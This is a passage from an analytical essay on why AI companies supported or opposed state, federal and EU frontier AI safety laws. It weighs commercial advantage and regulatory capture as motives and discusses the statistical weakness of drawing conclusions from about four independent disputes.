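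Anthropic did the opposite of OpenAI, strongly supporting outside evaluations in Massachusetts but making a weaker proposal for Congress. AI safety groups care whether a law is state or federal mostly because federal law can preempt state law. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits, praised the July bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage counts as an ally of the Leading the Future network, also praised the bill. Both groups could support federal action while disagreeing about how it should affect state laws.

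### Commercial advantage

The remaining explanation is that companies support rules that hurt their competitors. The best-known version is the charge of regulatory capture, that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. According to Gage, the investors and companies behind Leading the Future believe that regulation entrenches incumbents. If large developers wanted frontier laws to shut out smaller rivals, one would expect them to have supported those laws early and loudly.

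Most of the largest AI companies did not support SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten argued that OpenAI, Meta and Google had refuted the charge that large companies were pushing for safety laws by opposing the bill. Their opposition is good evidence against a joint plan by the largest companies to pass SB 1047, but weaker evidence about other bills or about Anthropic.

The thresholds also count against the charge, because they exempt most startups. The charge is stronger for a company just above a threshold. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. That difference could discourage a growing company, but it probably wouldn't keep one out of a business where training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

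Mistral's position in 2023 does not fit a simple commercial explanation, because the company criticised an upper tier that would mainly have burdened its rivals. Anthropic's motive for supporting SB 53 is ambiguous. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, Anthropic argued that the law would stop rivals from dropping their safety commitments to gain an edge. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would say this, but so would one that sincerely wanted to be careful and feared losing customers to a less careful rival.

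The record better fits another form of capture, in which companies help write rules that they find easy to follow. Examples include OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom, the industry's lobbying over the RAISE Act and Anthropic's federal draft. None of these requests would have excluded a smaller rival, but all would have made the law less demanding for large developers. This form of capture is hard to tell apart from ordinary lobbying against costs.

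### Few independent cases

The table covers 13 actors and seven measures on the five-step scale, but only 38 of the 91 possible positions are filled. Some companies probably opposed measures on which their positions are blank, but left the lobbying to a trade association. For example, the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, wrote to Illinois legislators against SB 315, on which Google's own position is blank. The missing positions could therefore make large companies look more favourable to regulation than they were.

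The filled positions are not independent either. New York copied much of California's law, Illinois copied from both, and trade associations reused their arguments from one state to the next. In 2024 CalChamber and CCIA opposed SB 1047 in the same coalition letter. It is more realistic to count about four separate disputes: the EU's model rules, SB 1047, the disclosure laws of 2025 and 2026, and the later proposals for outside evaluations.

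With so few cases, an explanation can look good by luck. Suppose an explanation's predictions of whether a given company will support or oppose the rules are no better than coin tosses. It then has a (1/2)^4 chance, or 1 in 16, of being right in all four disputes. With six such explanations whose predictions are unrelated, the chance that at least one is right every time is 1 − (15/16)^6, or about 32%.

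More cases would make the comparison more reliable, but positions alone cannot prove a motive. A developer that opposes evaluations may fear the expense, doubt that they work, want to hide something, or believe that a federal agency would do them better. Internal documents would be better evidence, but very few are public. Anthropic's leaked draft is one of them, and the company's motive is still uncertain.

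Companies' responses to the SAFE AI Act could help distinguish some of the explanations, because it combines federal rules with new liability and government evaluators. A company whose real objection was to a patchwork of state laws might accept the act, although it would leave stricter state laws in force. A company that objected to liability or to the cost of outside testing would probably oppose it, even though it is federal.
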